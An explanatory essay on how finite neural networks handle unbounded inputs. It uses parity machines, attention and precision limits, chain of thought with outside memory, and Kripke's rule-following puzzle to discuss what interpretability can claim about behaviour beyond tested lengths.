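# How to explain a finite neural network's behaviour on unbounded inputs

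## What does it mean to explain a network on inputs without end?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them gradually until the outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right, and then the parameters stay fixed. The intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input. Each layer of the network computes new activations from those of the layer before, and the last layer produces the output.

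Developers design a neural network's training, but they don't write the method the trained network uses to do its task. Training leaves that method in the parameters, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) compare this work to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. Researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, then test the proposal. The paper defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal.

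Explaining a network's behaviour on every possible input is demanding, because many tasks have no limit on their possible inputs. A sentence can always take another clause, and a number in a sum can always take another digit. Inputs are unbounded when the set of possible inputs has no longest or largest member. The set of all finite strings of 0s and 1s is one example, and it is infinite even though each string in it is finite. The question of how a finite system can handle such inputs is older than modern neural networks. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza et al., 2025) connects it to the linguists' notion of productivity, the ability to make "infinite use of finite means", a phrase that Chomsky took from Humboldt. Machine-learning researchers now study much the same ability as length generalization, which is correct behaviour on inputs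 longer than any seen in training.

How a network handles longer inputs depends on its design. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a hidden state, which is a fixed-length list of activations. At each step, it uses the same parameters to compute the next state from the current state and the incoming symbol. Anything the network retains about the first thousand symbols must be in that list when the next symbol arrives.

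A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a separate list of activations for each position in the input. Each layer begins with attention. For each position, attention computes a weight for every position that it may draw on (in a language model, itself and the earlier ones), takes the weighted average of their contributions, and adds the result to the position's own list. A small network then transforms each list separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe attention as the part that moves information between positions. A longer input means more positions, but the number of layers stays the same. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) stress in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that a transformer can in principle recompute its answer from the whole input at every step, whereas a recurrent network has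 to carry a running result forward.

### An example: is the number of 1s odd?

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It is a useful example because it is simple enough to understand completely. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) defines it for every length n as the remainder when x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ is divided by 2, which is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one.

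That definition is a rule, meaning a finite statement of which output goes with each input in its domain. It doesn't specify how to find the output. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a rule, and different algorithms can compute the same one. For parity, one can count all the 1s and check whether the total is divisible by two, or split the string in half, find the parity of each half and compare them. Flipping any one symbol flips the answer, so a procedure that skips even one symbol will be wrong on some strings.

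The crudest device for the job is a table that lists every string beside its answer. For strings of exactly n symbols the table needs 2ⁿ entries: 8 for three symbols, about a million for twenty, and for 256 symbols a number with 78 digits. A finite-state machine does the same job with far less. This is a device with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and moves between states by a fixed table. For parity two states are enough, "even" and "odd", with "even" as the starting point, and the machine has four transitions:

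| Present state | Next state on reading 0 | Next state on reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even | even | odd |
| odd | odd | even |

On the string 1011, the machine passes through the states odd, odd, even and odd. It stops in "odd", which is correct because the string has three 1s.

The table and the machine agree on every string of n symbols. Before the machine reads anything, it has read no 1s, so its starting state, "even", is correct. Now suppose the state is correct after k symbols. If the next symbol is 0, neither the count of 1s nor the state changes. If it is 1, the count switches between even and odd, and so does the state. The state is therefore correct after k + 1 symbols and, by induction, after any number of symbols.

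That argument does not depend on n, so it covers every entry in the tables for three symbols and for 256, as well as strings longer than anyone will ever write. The table for n symbols has no entry for a string of n + 1 symbols. Someone could add the missing 2ⁿ⁺¹ entries, but they would need the rule to know what to write, because the existing entries do not determine the new ones.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) build their experiments in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* on this contrast. They define a task as a family of problems, one for each size n, with a single finite description. A large enough model might solve the task at one n by memorising a table, so they consider a model to have captured the task's structure only if it has a fixed size and solves the task at every n.

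The amount of training data a network needs is a clue to whether it resembles the table or the machine. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained networks on parity with only the final answer as feedback, and searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded on held-out strings. An LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network, handled strings of up to 30 symbols after 54 examples. More than two billion such strings exist, so the LSTM cannot have succeeded by memorising them. A six-layer transformer needed 549 examples for strings of up to ten symbols, over a quarter of all such strings, and it never learned the task when the limit was 20 symbols.

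Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared how many examples a network needed to learn addition modulo 5 on up to ten numbers with the total needed to train a separate network for each length. If a network built a new solution for each length, the two numbers should be about equal. A transformer that learned to write out its partial sums needed more than three times as many examples as the separate networks needed in total. Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that its solutions for different lengths compete for the network's capacity. The LSTM benefited from learning the lengths together under two of the three training formats. All of this evidence is indirect, because a network that learns from 54 examples has no table inside it but could still be using many solutions other than the two-state machine.

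### Looking inside

To explain more, we have to look inside the network for a mechanism, which is the set of parts in that particular network, and their causal interactions, that produce an output. A mechanism belongs to one set of trained parameters, whereas a rule such as parity is defined independently of any network. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways.

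Researchers usually describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they say produces a given behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a working definition in which the circuit, left intact, must retain a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task when a stated procedure interferes with the rest of the network.

The test relies on intervention, which means setting an internal value by hand and observing the effect on the output. Suppose a researcher suspects that one activation, u, in a recurrent network's hidden state holds the running parity. The researcher first runs the network on 1001 and records u after the third symbol, when the network has read one 1 and the parity is odd. Next, the researcher runs the network on 1011, which has three 1s, and it answers "odd". The researcher then runs 1011 again but overwrites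 u with the recorded value after the third symbol, when the true parity is even. If u alone carries the running parity, the last 1 should turn odd into even, and the network should wrongly answer "even". If the answer stays the same, the parity must be stored somewhere else, or in more than one place.

This technique is called activation patching. It is an interchange intervention, which gives an internal part of the network the value it would have had on a different input.

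### Three claims

Suppose that this experiment, and many more like it, come out as predicted. It is then tempting to say that the researcher has explained how the network computes parity. That sentence can mean any of three things:

1. The network gave the right output on the inputs tried.
2. A named part of the network caused those outputs.
3. The same part will give the right output on every input.

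Running a network shows whether its outputs are right on the inputs tested. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) presents a hybrid design in which a transformer also passes a state from each symbol to the next. After training on at most 40 bits of parity, two versions of it scored 100 per cent at 256 bits in every training run, while an ordinary transformer stayed at chance. However, a test can cover only a tiny fraction of the 256-bit strings, and this result does not establish how the network behaves on longer ones. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that recurrence can substantially improve length generalization on tasks of this kind, which require a network to track a changing state, but that performance approaches chance on much longer sequences.

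The claim about causes needs evidence from interventions, and that evidence covers only the conditions tested. A patching study typically reports an average. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that this average belongs to a particular population of tests, defined by the pairs of inputs used and the way components were chosen. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their running example. If changing some activations changes the refusals, this shows that intervening there has that effect under the tested conditions. It does not show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network may also produce refusals, or that the finding carries over to new kinds of prompt.

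Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half can be read as saying more than their evidence supports. That fraction is uncertain because the study was a pilot and its results depend on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes". They attribute the mismatch more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

A claim about every input concerns infinitely many runs, almost none of which will ever take place, and it can be false while the other two are true. For example, a recurrent network might hold the running parity in u, while a second activation rises with each symbol and, after the thousandth, stops u from changing. On strings of up to 256 symbols, this network makes no errors, and every patch of u has the effect that the two-state machine predicts. On random strings of more than a thousand symbols, it does no better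 than chance. The claim can also be false when every output is correct. Past some length, a different part of the network might track the parity instead, and an explanation that names u would then be false.

Scope, the set of inputs for which an explanation is claimed to hold, separates the good explanation of the freezing network from the bad one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes scope in its definition of a faithful explanation. An explanation is faithful to a model over a data distribution to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations on inputs from that distribution. "u holds the running parity" is a good explanation of the freezing network over strings of up to 256 symbols.

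A researcher can always narrow the scope of an explanation, even to only the inputs tested. But doing so removes most of its value as a guide to behaviour, because the outputs for those inputs are already on record and people want an explanation largely for the inputs that nobody has run.

A proof can justify extending a claim from the inputs tried to every input. The proof for the two-state machine was easy because its four transitions were available to inspect. Kozachinskiy and colleagues did something comparable for a four-layer transformer, choosing its parameters themselves and proving that it computes parity at every length. They also proved that no one-layer transformer can do this.

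Training offers no such design to inspect, and it may not find a solution at all. The small four-layer transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on parity could not fit even their own training data: with strings of eight symbols, accuracy stayed between about 50 and 59 per cent. (The six-layer transformers of Ebrahimi and colleagues did learn strings of that length, so a good deal hangs on the details of training.)

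When training succeeds, it produces a long list of numbers with no states marked on it. Someone has to identify which activations correspond to "even" and "odd", a matching that the theory of causal abstraction tries to make precise, or read a whole program out of the parameters. That program could be written in RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They then have to show that the network follows the four transitions at the ten-millionth symbol as it did at the tenth. The question is what could justify this claim when both the network and the list of tests are finite.

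## In what sense can a finite network handle inputs of any length?

A device with finitely many parameters can handle inputs of every length. The two-state parity machine gives the right answer on all strings, and longer strings don't use up any resource. A real network, however, relies on resources that run out as inputs get longer.

One limit is numerical precision. A computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, so an activation can take only finitely many values. A recurrent network with 100 activations of 16 bits each has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ hidden states, a number with 482 digits. Another limit is the context window, the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary) that a transformer can process at once.

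Position codes, the numbers that mark each token's position in the input, can run out too. Some transformers learn a separate code for each position up to a fixed maximum, and later positions have no code. Others compute the code from a formula. Rotary codes, for example, rotate pairs of activations through an angle that grows with the position. A formula gives a code for any position, but the network was trained only on the codes for positions that occurred in its training inputs.

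### Why a language model is a finite-state machine

A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K tokens computes its next token from the window alone. There are V possible contexts of one token, V² of two, and so on up to Vᴷ of K tokens. The total is only slightly more than Vᴷ when V is large.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, treat each of these contexts as a state. When the model writes a token, it moves to the next state by adding that token to the context and, if the window was already full, dropping the oldest one. The result is a Markov chain, a finite-state machine that moves by fixed probabilities instead of a fixed table. For a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, they ran the model on every context and wrote out the whole machine, which has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model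 of 2020, they estimate about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text.

Most of those contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests counting only the meaningful ones. If b tokens can sensibly follow any given context, there are about V × bᴷ⁻¹ meaningful contexts. With b = 10, GPT-3 would still have more than 10²⁰⁵¹.

So a language model of this kind is in principle a finite-state machine, but knowing this explains almost nothing about it. Every model with the same vocabulary and window has the same states, even an untrained one with random parameters. The models differ only in their transitions, and listing a model's transitions means recording its output for every context, which is the crude table of answers again. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the general problem with case-by-case accounts using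 a squirrel that reliably reaches a bird feeder. If we explain each route by the physical events along it, we get a different explanation for every starting point, joined by "or". Saying that the squirrel represents where the feeder is covers all the routes at once.

The number of states is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Two states are enough to compute the parity of a string of any length, but a model with an enormous number of states can fail at this task once the string is longer than its window of K symbols. Suppose two strings of K + 1 symbols differ only in the first symbol, so that one has odd parity and the other even. A model that drops the first symbol to make room is left with the same window in both cases, so it gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong.

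### A calculator that adds

People say that a pocket calculator adds, although one with an eight-digit display can't show the answer to 99,999,999 + 1. It can accept only 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers, so in principle a table could replace it. "It adds" is still the better explanation because, in a simple design, the calculator uses the same procedure in every column to combine two digits and a carry. Knowing this, we can predict what it will do with sums that nobody has tried, where it will fail (when a carry leaves the eighth column), and what the same design would do with a ninth column.

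Linguists call this sort of idealization competence. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) separates a speaker's competence from performance, which is what the speaker actually says and understands. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* describes competence as the idealized capacity of a language system, ignoring memory size, processing time and distraction. Competence includes rules for producing and recognising sentences, so it specifies more than which output goes with which input.

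Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), used the idealization to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. In the reconstruction by Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, the capacity for thought is unbounded "under appropriate idealization", and only a system that builds complex representations out of simpler ones and operates on them according to that structure could have such a capacity. Fodor and Pylyshyn knew that a critic could deny that the capacity is unbounded, since nobody ever thinks infinitely many thoughts. They therefore gave a second argument, from systematicity, which needs only the observation that related abilities occur together. In an example from Vegner and colleagues, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".

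The idealization assumes that we can imagine the same system with more memory. This is easy for the calculator but was harder for the networks of 1988, whose only memory, according to Fodor and Pylyshyn, was their connection weights. If they are right, adding memory means adding connections, which makes a different network. Transformers are a partial exception because their working memory grows with the input while their parameters stay the same, so it makes sense to ask what a given transformer would do with a larger context window.

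The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objects to this whole style of argument. He points out that brains are finite, so without external memory they are equivalent to very large finite-state machines, whatever we say about their competence. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) allows that idealized people have the power of a general-purpose computer in one sense, since a person can follow any instructions they can memorise, on any data they can memorise, until memory runs out. But he denies that this tells us how the brain achieves this. Engineers can build devices with the same finite-state behaviour in many ways, some digital and some not, so we can find out which one the brain uses only by examining brains.

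This objection doesn't apply to the calculator, even though the calculator is also equivalent to a finite-state machine. We can justifiably say that the calculator adds because we can inspect the procedure it repeats from column to column. But the objection does mean that we can't infer an unbounded algorithm from a network's outputs alone, which is a serious restriction for trained networks.

Another worry is that a defender can excuse any wrong answer as a failure of performance rather than competence. Sometimes the excuse is justified. Language models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, attribute this to the input format: the model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. If so, the errors should become rarer when the letters arrive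 as separate tokens. But when a model fails a well-designed test, Vegner and colleagues note that it may lack the right representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them, for instance because another component interferes. Telling these cases apart requires examining the model's internals.

A good idealization also helps to explain the failures. English grammar permits "the rat that the cat that the dog chased bit ran away", but hardly anyone can follow it. *In Defense of Idealizations* cites Chomsky's suggestion that the difficulty comes partly from general limits on memory and partly from having to start analysing a clause while still analysing another of the same type. We could not describe this difficulty without the idealized grammar. On such a view, an idealized description can be literally, if approximately, true. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan understands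 the mathematical functions that scientists attribute to the visual system in this way, and adds that they may have to revise the description in light of evidence about performance.

### What changes when the model can write things down

A language model can use text as memory, much as people use pencil and paper, by writing intermediate steps before its answer. This practice is known as chain of thought. The steps become part of the input for later tokens. To find the parity of a string, for example, the model can write "odd" or "even" after each symbol and use that word to work out the next one.

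To measure what a transformer gains by writing out intermediate steps, theorists compare it with a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape. Many proofs show that transformers with written steps can do whatever a Turing machine can. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of these proofs let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the input. They argue that such a proof applies to a family of transformers, one for each problem size, whereas people who use a language model have only one.

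Some of the growth is slow. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses precision that grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. In base two, that quantity rises from 4 to 5 as the steps increase from about 65,000 to about four billion. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the parameters and precision fixed and lets only the window grow, to about the amount of memory the Turing machine uses. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shortens the window by running the same layers repeatedly, without adding parameters. Whether a transformer with a longer window is still the same transformer is partly a matter of definition, but a task whose memory needs grow without limit requires some source of memory that can also grow.

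Cui and colleagues then hold the window, the precision and the parameters fixed, and ask what the whole system can do when the text outgrows the window. It depends on the software that decides which text to keep:

| What the software does with text that doesn't fit | Most that the whole system can do |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | What a finite-state machine can do |
| Slides the window along the text, deleting a token at the front for each one the model adds at the end | What a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the input |
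| Lets the model read and write an outside memory | What any Turing machine can do |

Summaries are enough for parity, because the model can record all it needs to know about the symbols so far in a single word, "odd" or "even". They are not enough for checking a binary addition or recognising a palindrome, where the amount to remember grows with the input. With a sliding window, the text acts as a tape that circulates past the model, and a window of only two tokens is then enough. Cui and colleagues point out that if the software can run arbitrary Python programs, the whole system is as powerful as a Turing machine, whichever transformer it contains. An explanation of such a system has to identify which part performs the computation.

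*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside memory made language models more accurate on long arithmetic expressions. The researchers gave three models 1,300 expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one condition, the model answered in a single response, with room to reason. In the other, a program stored the expression, the model repeatedly chose an operation and worked it out, and the program wrote each result back. With 30 operators, the second method was more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. On short expressions it did no better and sometimes worse, because it involves many separate steps and a single error ruins the answer. If each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a thousand-step calculation is right only about 37 per cent of the time.

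Outside memory also makes the system easier to explain. If every call to the model processes a short piece of text in a fixed format, there are finitely many cases to get right. If the model gets them right, and the memory and surrounding program also work, we can use an induction like the one for the parity machine to show that the system handles expressions of any length correctly.

### How attention spreads out

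Without outside memory, a transformer has to find what it needs by attention among everything in the window. Each attention calculation, or head, gives every position a score and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function: it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose a head's task is to copy from one particular position, whose score leads all the others by g. If the other scores are equal and there are n positions, the right one receives this share of the attention:

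eᵍ / (eᵍ + n − 1)

Each wrong position has little weight, but their number grows while the lead stays the same. With g = 10, eᵍ is about 22,026, which gives the following shares:

| Positions (n) | Share of attention on the right one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% |
| 10,000 | 68.8% |
| 22,027 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 18.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2% |

On inputs of up to a thousand tokens, this head picks out the right position almost perfectly, so someone who tested it only at those lengths would see no sign of a problem. To keep the share at one half, the lead must equal the natural logarithm of n − 1, which means it must rise by about 2.3 every time the input becomes ten times longer.

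Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that the gap between attention scores in a standard transformer can't keep growing with input length. The first layer starts from a finite vocabulary, and attention only takes weighted averages, so the activations, and therefore the scores, stay within fixed bounds at any input length n. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, no position can receive more than e^δ/n of the attention, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The researchers also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was concentrated on the right item at those sizes, but spread towards uniform as they kept doubling the set.

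How soon this matters depends on the head. The same researchers ran two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap between each head's highest and lowest scores. The average gap in the smaller model was 5.69, and a head with that gap can keep half its attention on one position only if there are no more than about 300 positions. The largest gap in the bigger model was 32.74, which is enough for more than a hundred trillion positions. These figures come from a single input, and many heads don't need to single out one position. A share below one half also doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, since later layers may still be able to pick up the signal.

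Replacing softmax can avoid the problem. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses a function that gives low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero, and the lead it needs doesn't depend on n. But *SEMA* (2025) finds the same spreading in two other variants, linear and differential attention.

### What fixed precision rules out

Rounding also limits the length of input a network can handle. For example, an attention head that gives every position equal weight can compute the fraction of 1s in a string, and later layers can use that fraction to work out whether the count is odd. With exact arithmetic and a known length, the fraction always determines the count. But in half precision, a common 16-bit format, the numbers between one half and 1 are 1/2048 apart. In strings longer than 2,048 symbols, counts that differ by one give fractions closer together than that, so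 the network must store the same fraction for some odd count and some even count. With 32-bit numbers, this happens beyond about 16.8 million symbols.

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) identifies exactly which tasks fixed-precision transformers can do when each position attends only to earlier ones. Previous work had shown that these transformers can do no more than C-RASP, the member of the RASP family restricted to counting and comparing. In the main version of the model, which has no position codes, the transformers can do exactly the tasks that a finite-state machine can do without returning to a state it has left. The parity machine returns to "even" at every second 1, and no machine that never returns to an earlier state can compute parity. So no transformer of this kind computes parity on strings of every length, however many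 layers it has.

The proof shows how much an algorithm may have to change to suit limited precision. To check whether the letter *a* has occurred earlier, a head could spread its attention evenly over all the earlier *a*s. But if there are too many, each weight rounds to zero and the head detects none of them. Li and Cotterell fix this by adding a second layer that attends only to those *a*s where the first layer still detected an earlier *a*. The number of such *a*s has a fixed upper limit, so their weights don't round to zero.

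They also trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. The transformers scored 100 per cent on every task the theory allows and consistently made errors on the others. This is good evidence that the theory fits trained networks, but it doesn't establish that any one of those networks is right at length 501, because the theorem shows only that some suitable setting of the parameters exists.

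Qiao and colleagues extend the limits to transformers that write intermediate steps. They prove that no single standard softmax transformer with rotary position codes and finite precision can evaluate every arithmetic expression. A sum such as 1 + 1 + 1 + … has a different value at each length, but finite precision makes the rotary codes repeat and rounds small attention weights to zero.

Even with exact arithmetic, changing one token other than the last changes the scores of the possible next tokens by at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n, where L is the number of layers. Some tasks require different answers for two long inputs that differ in only one such token. The model must at some point output different tokens for the two inputs, but until then the texts differ only in that one token, so the scores are almost equal. On such a task, the model therefore can't score the right token higher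 by a fixed margin on every input. It could still be right by an ever smaller margin, so the bound is compatible with the four-layer transformer that Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved correct on parity at every length.

These results limit transformers that use the usual kind of attention, but not all fixed-precision transformers. The transformer in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* avoids the limits by attending only at fixed distances from the current position. The results also show that similar-sounding idealizations can have very different effects. Imagining a calculator with more columns doesn't change its procedure, but imagining a transformer with exact arithmetic can give it abilities that no fixed-precision version has at any size.

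An explanation of a real network on unbounded inputs therefore needs an idealized algorithm and an account of where the network departs from it. For the copying head, the explanation could be "It copies from the matching position, whose score is at least 10 higher than any other, so the match gets most of the attention in inputs of up to about 22,000 tokens." The copying rule covers inputs that nobody has run, and the token limit is the length beyond which we should no longer rely on that rule.

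A calculator's designers meant it to add, so we know what counts as a departure from its rule. Nobody wrote down what a trained network was meant to do internally. If its answers stop fitting the expected rule at 22,000 tokens, one person can say that it followed that rule and then broke down, and another that it was following a different rule all along, one that changes at that length.

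## Does finite evidence settle which rule a network follows?

Saul Kripke gave this dispute its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using a person who does sums. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called quus:

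x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

The number 57 is only an example. Quus could instead diverge from plus just after the largest number you have ever added, so that every sum you have done fits both rules. Infinitely many other rules fit those sums too.

The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic also allows you a perfect memory of everything you have done. The sceptic challenges you to name the fact about you that made "plus" mean plus. That fact would have to pick out one function and explain why you *ought* to answer 125, not just predict that you will.

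Nelson Goodman had raised a similar puzzle about prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support predicting that the first emerald examined after the date will be green and that it will be blue. Which description looks simpler depends on the words we start with. We need a date to define "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue", but Goodman pointed out that we would also need one to define "green" if we started with "grue" and a matching word, "bleen".

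For a neural network, the two puzzles become separate questions. Goodman's is what the network will output on longer inputs. The parameters determine the answer, but tests on short inputs may not reveal it. Kripke's is what to call the network's behaviour once we know it. For example, short tests can't reveal that the imaginary parity network freezes after a thousand symbols, and someone who knows everything about the freeze can still ask whether it is a fault.

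### Dispositions and breakdowns

A natural reply to Kripke is that you meant plus because you *would* have answered 125 if anyone had asked. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and you can likewise be disposed to give sums nobody has asked for.

Kripke's first answer is that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before hearing them in full, so nobody has a disposition to add them. His second answer is that some people are disposed to forget to carry. If what they mean is whatever they are disposed to answer, then they never make a mistake, because they correctly follow a function that leaves out some carries. Appealing to what a person would answer with unlimited memory and no slips doesn't solve the problem, because countless changes to a brain would enlarge its memory, and different changes would lead to different answers. If we choose the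 changes that make the person give the sum, we have assumed that the person meant plus.

In a 1984 lecture, Kripke applied this argument to machines. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs the lecture from a transcript. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states resemble the states of a program, which could run on many kinds of hardware. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can add, but it can't multiply numbers of every size. A Turing machine can, but any physical version of one sometimes makes errors and eventually stops for good. Kripke therefore asks what makes a device multiply rather than "nultiply", which means giving the product when the inputs are below some enormous number N and zero otherwise.

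Kripke argues that a device malfunctions only relative to a program, so we can't show that it multiplies by saying it would always give the product if it didn't malfunction. Burgess considers this the most important point in the lecture. If the device's gears jam at N and it shows zero from then on, it is a broken multiplier relative to one program and a perfect nultiplier relative to another. We know which program counts for a calculator from its designers' intentions, but if the same object had fallen from the sky, we couldn't tell from its physics alone.

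Philosophers disagree about how far Kripke's argument extends. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, applies it to ordinary computers and concludes that it threatens their definition as machines that perform computations. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) argues that no physical thing follows a mathematical rule by virtue of its physical properties alone. Stabler (1987), however, defends the usual account of physical computation in *Kripke on Functionalism and Automata* and maintains that it can answer Kripke without circular reasoning.

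We can explain a good deal about a network without settling which rule it follows. Once we name a program, the claim that "considered as an adder, this network goes wrong after 20 digits" is arguably an ordinary physical one, as Burgess allows. Developers can name the program, since they trained the network on sums and wanted it to add. Their intention makes a wrong sum an error, but we can't learn from it which procedure inside the network produced the right ones.

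### Addition beyond the trained length

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models, with the training data in place of your past sums. They argue that testing a model on inputs unlike its training data doesn't solve the problem, because any finite set of tests only adds more cases to a finite history.

They consider several replies:

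- **Dispositions.** A trained model assigns probabilities to the next token in contexts it has never met, which looks like a disposition that covers new cases. They ask what justifies assuming that new cases will follow the pattern of the old ones.
- **Built-in biases.** One could design a model to favour the right rule, and transformers can in principle carry out any computable procedure. They answer that this doesn't show that a model can learn to follow new rules.
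- **Learning in the limit.** To judge whether every number in an endless list is positive, one can start by assuming "yes" and switch permanently to "no" at the first counterexample. This needs at most one change of mind, but it presupposes that "positive" keeps its meaning as the list grows, which is what the sceptic disputes.
- **Shared practice.** Kripke's own solution was that a community judges whether its members' answers agree with its own. Barman and colleagues reply that a model under test faces only a benchmark, a frozen record of past judgements.

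They also ran experiments. They fine-tuned six pretrained language models to add numbers of up to n digits, with n between 6 and 30, and then tested them on longer numbers. The table shows how often three of the models got the whole answer right:

| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
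| Llama-3.2-1B, number codes | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number codes | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, number codes | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The number codes give the model extra information about each number's value. The column labels mark which digits belong in the same column. They contain no procedure for carrying, yet they helped Qwen most on the longest sums, so part of the difficulty may be lining up the digits. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer sums test both whether a model can represent the numbers and whether it can add them.

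They also trained a simple classifier to read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's activations, using numbers up to 999. After plain fine-tuning, the classifier was right 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With number codes, it was right 84.8 per cent of the time, but the model still failed on almost every sum three or four digits longer than those it was trained on. Finding the right information inside a network on short inputs is therefore weak evidence about how it behaves on long ones.

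The models' sudden collapse is doubtful evidence that they have not learned the rule. Barman and colleagues read it that way because they expect a model that had learned the rule to degrade gracefully at worst. But an eight-digit calculator fails abruptly when a sum needs a ninth digit, and we still say that it adds. The collapse does show that these models get longer sums wrong, but ordinary testing already reveals that, and Kripke's argument matters most for the models that pass such tests.

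### Right answers from the wrong procedure

Another experiment used 214 pairs of school-level word problems to test whether ten models could form a general rule and apply it to new cases. A model might read about someone who collects eggs, uses some and sells the rest, and write the formula (a − b − c)d for the income. It then had to apply its own formula to a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6 and 90.2 per cent when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 per cent when they had to use their own formulas.

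Accuracy fell sharply when the largest number in the problem had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B dropped to 43.5 per cent, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, even though over 85 per cent of its formulas were still correct. But Qwen3-32B scored only 45.3 per cent on these numbers when it received the labelled quantities and solved the problem directly, so its difficulty was probably more with long arithmetic than with treating a formula as general.

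In the recursion test, the researchers gave the models the rule. The prompt contained a procedure for adding two numbers column by column, and the models had to write down every intermediate state before giving the sum. Between 5 and 35 digits, Qwen3-32B fell from 90 per cent correct to 39, and Llama-3.1-70B from 82 per cent to zero. (The Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so these scores are not a measure of what they can do at their best.)

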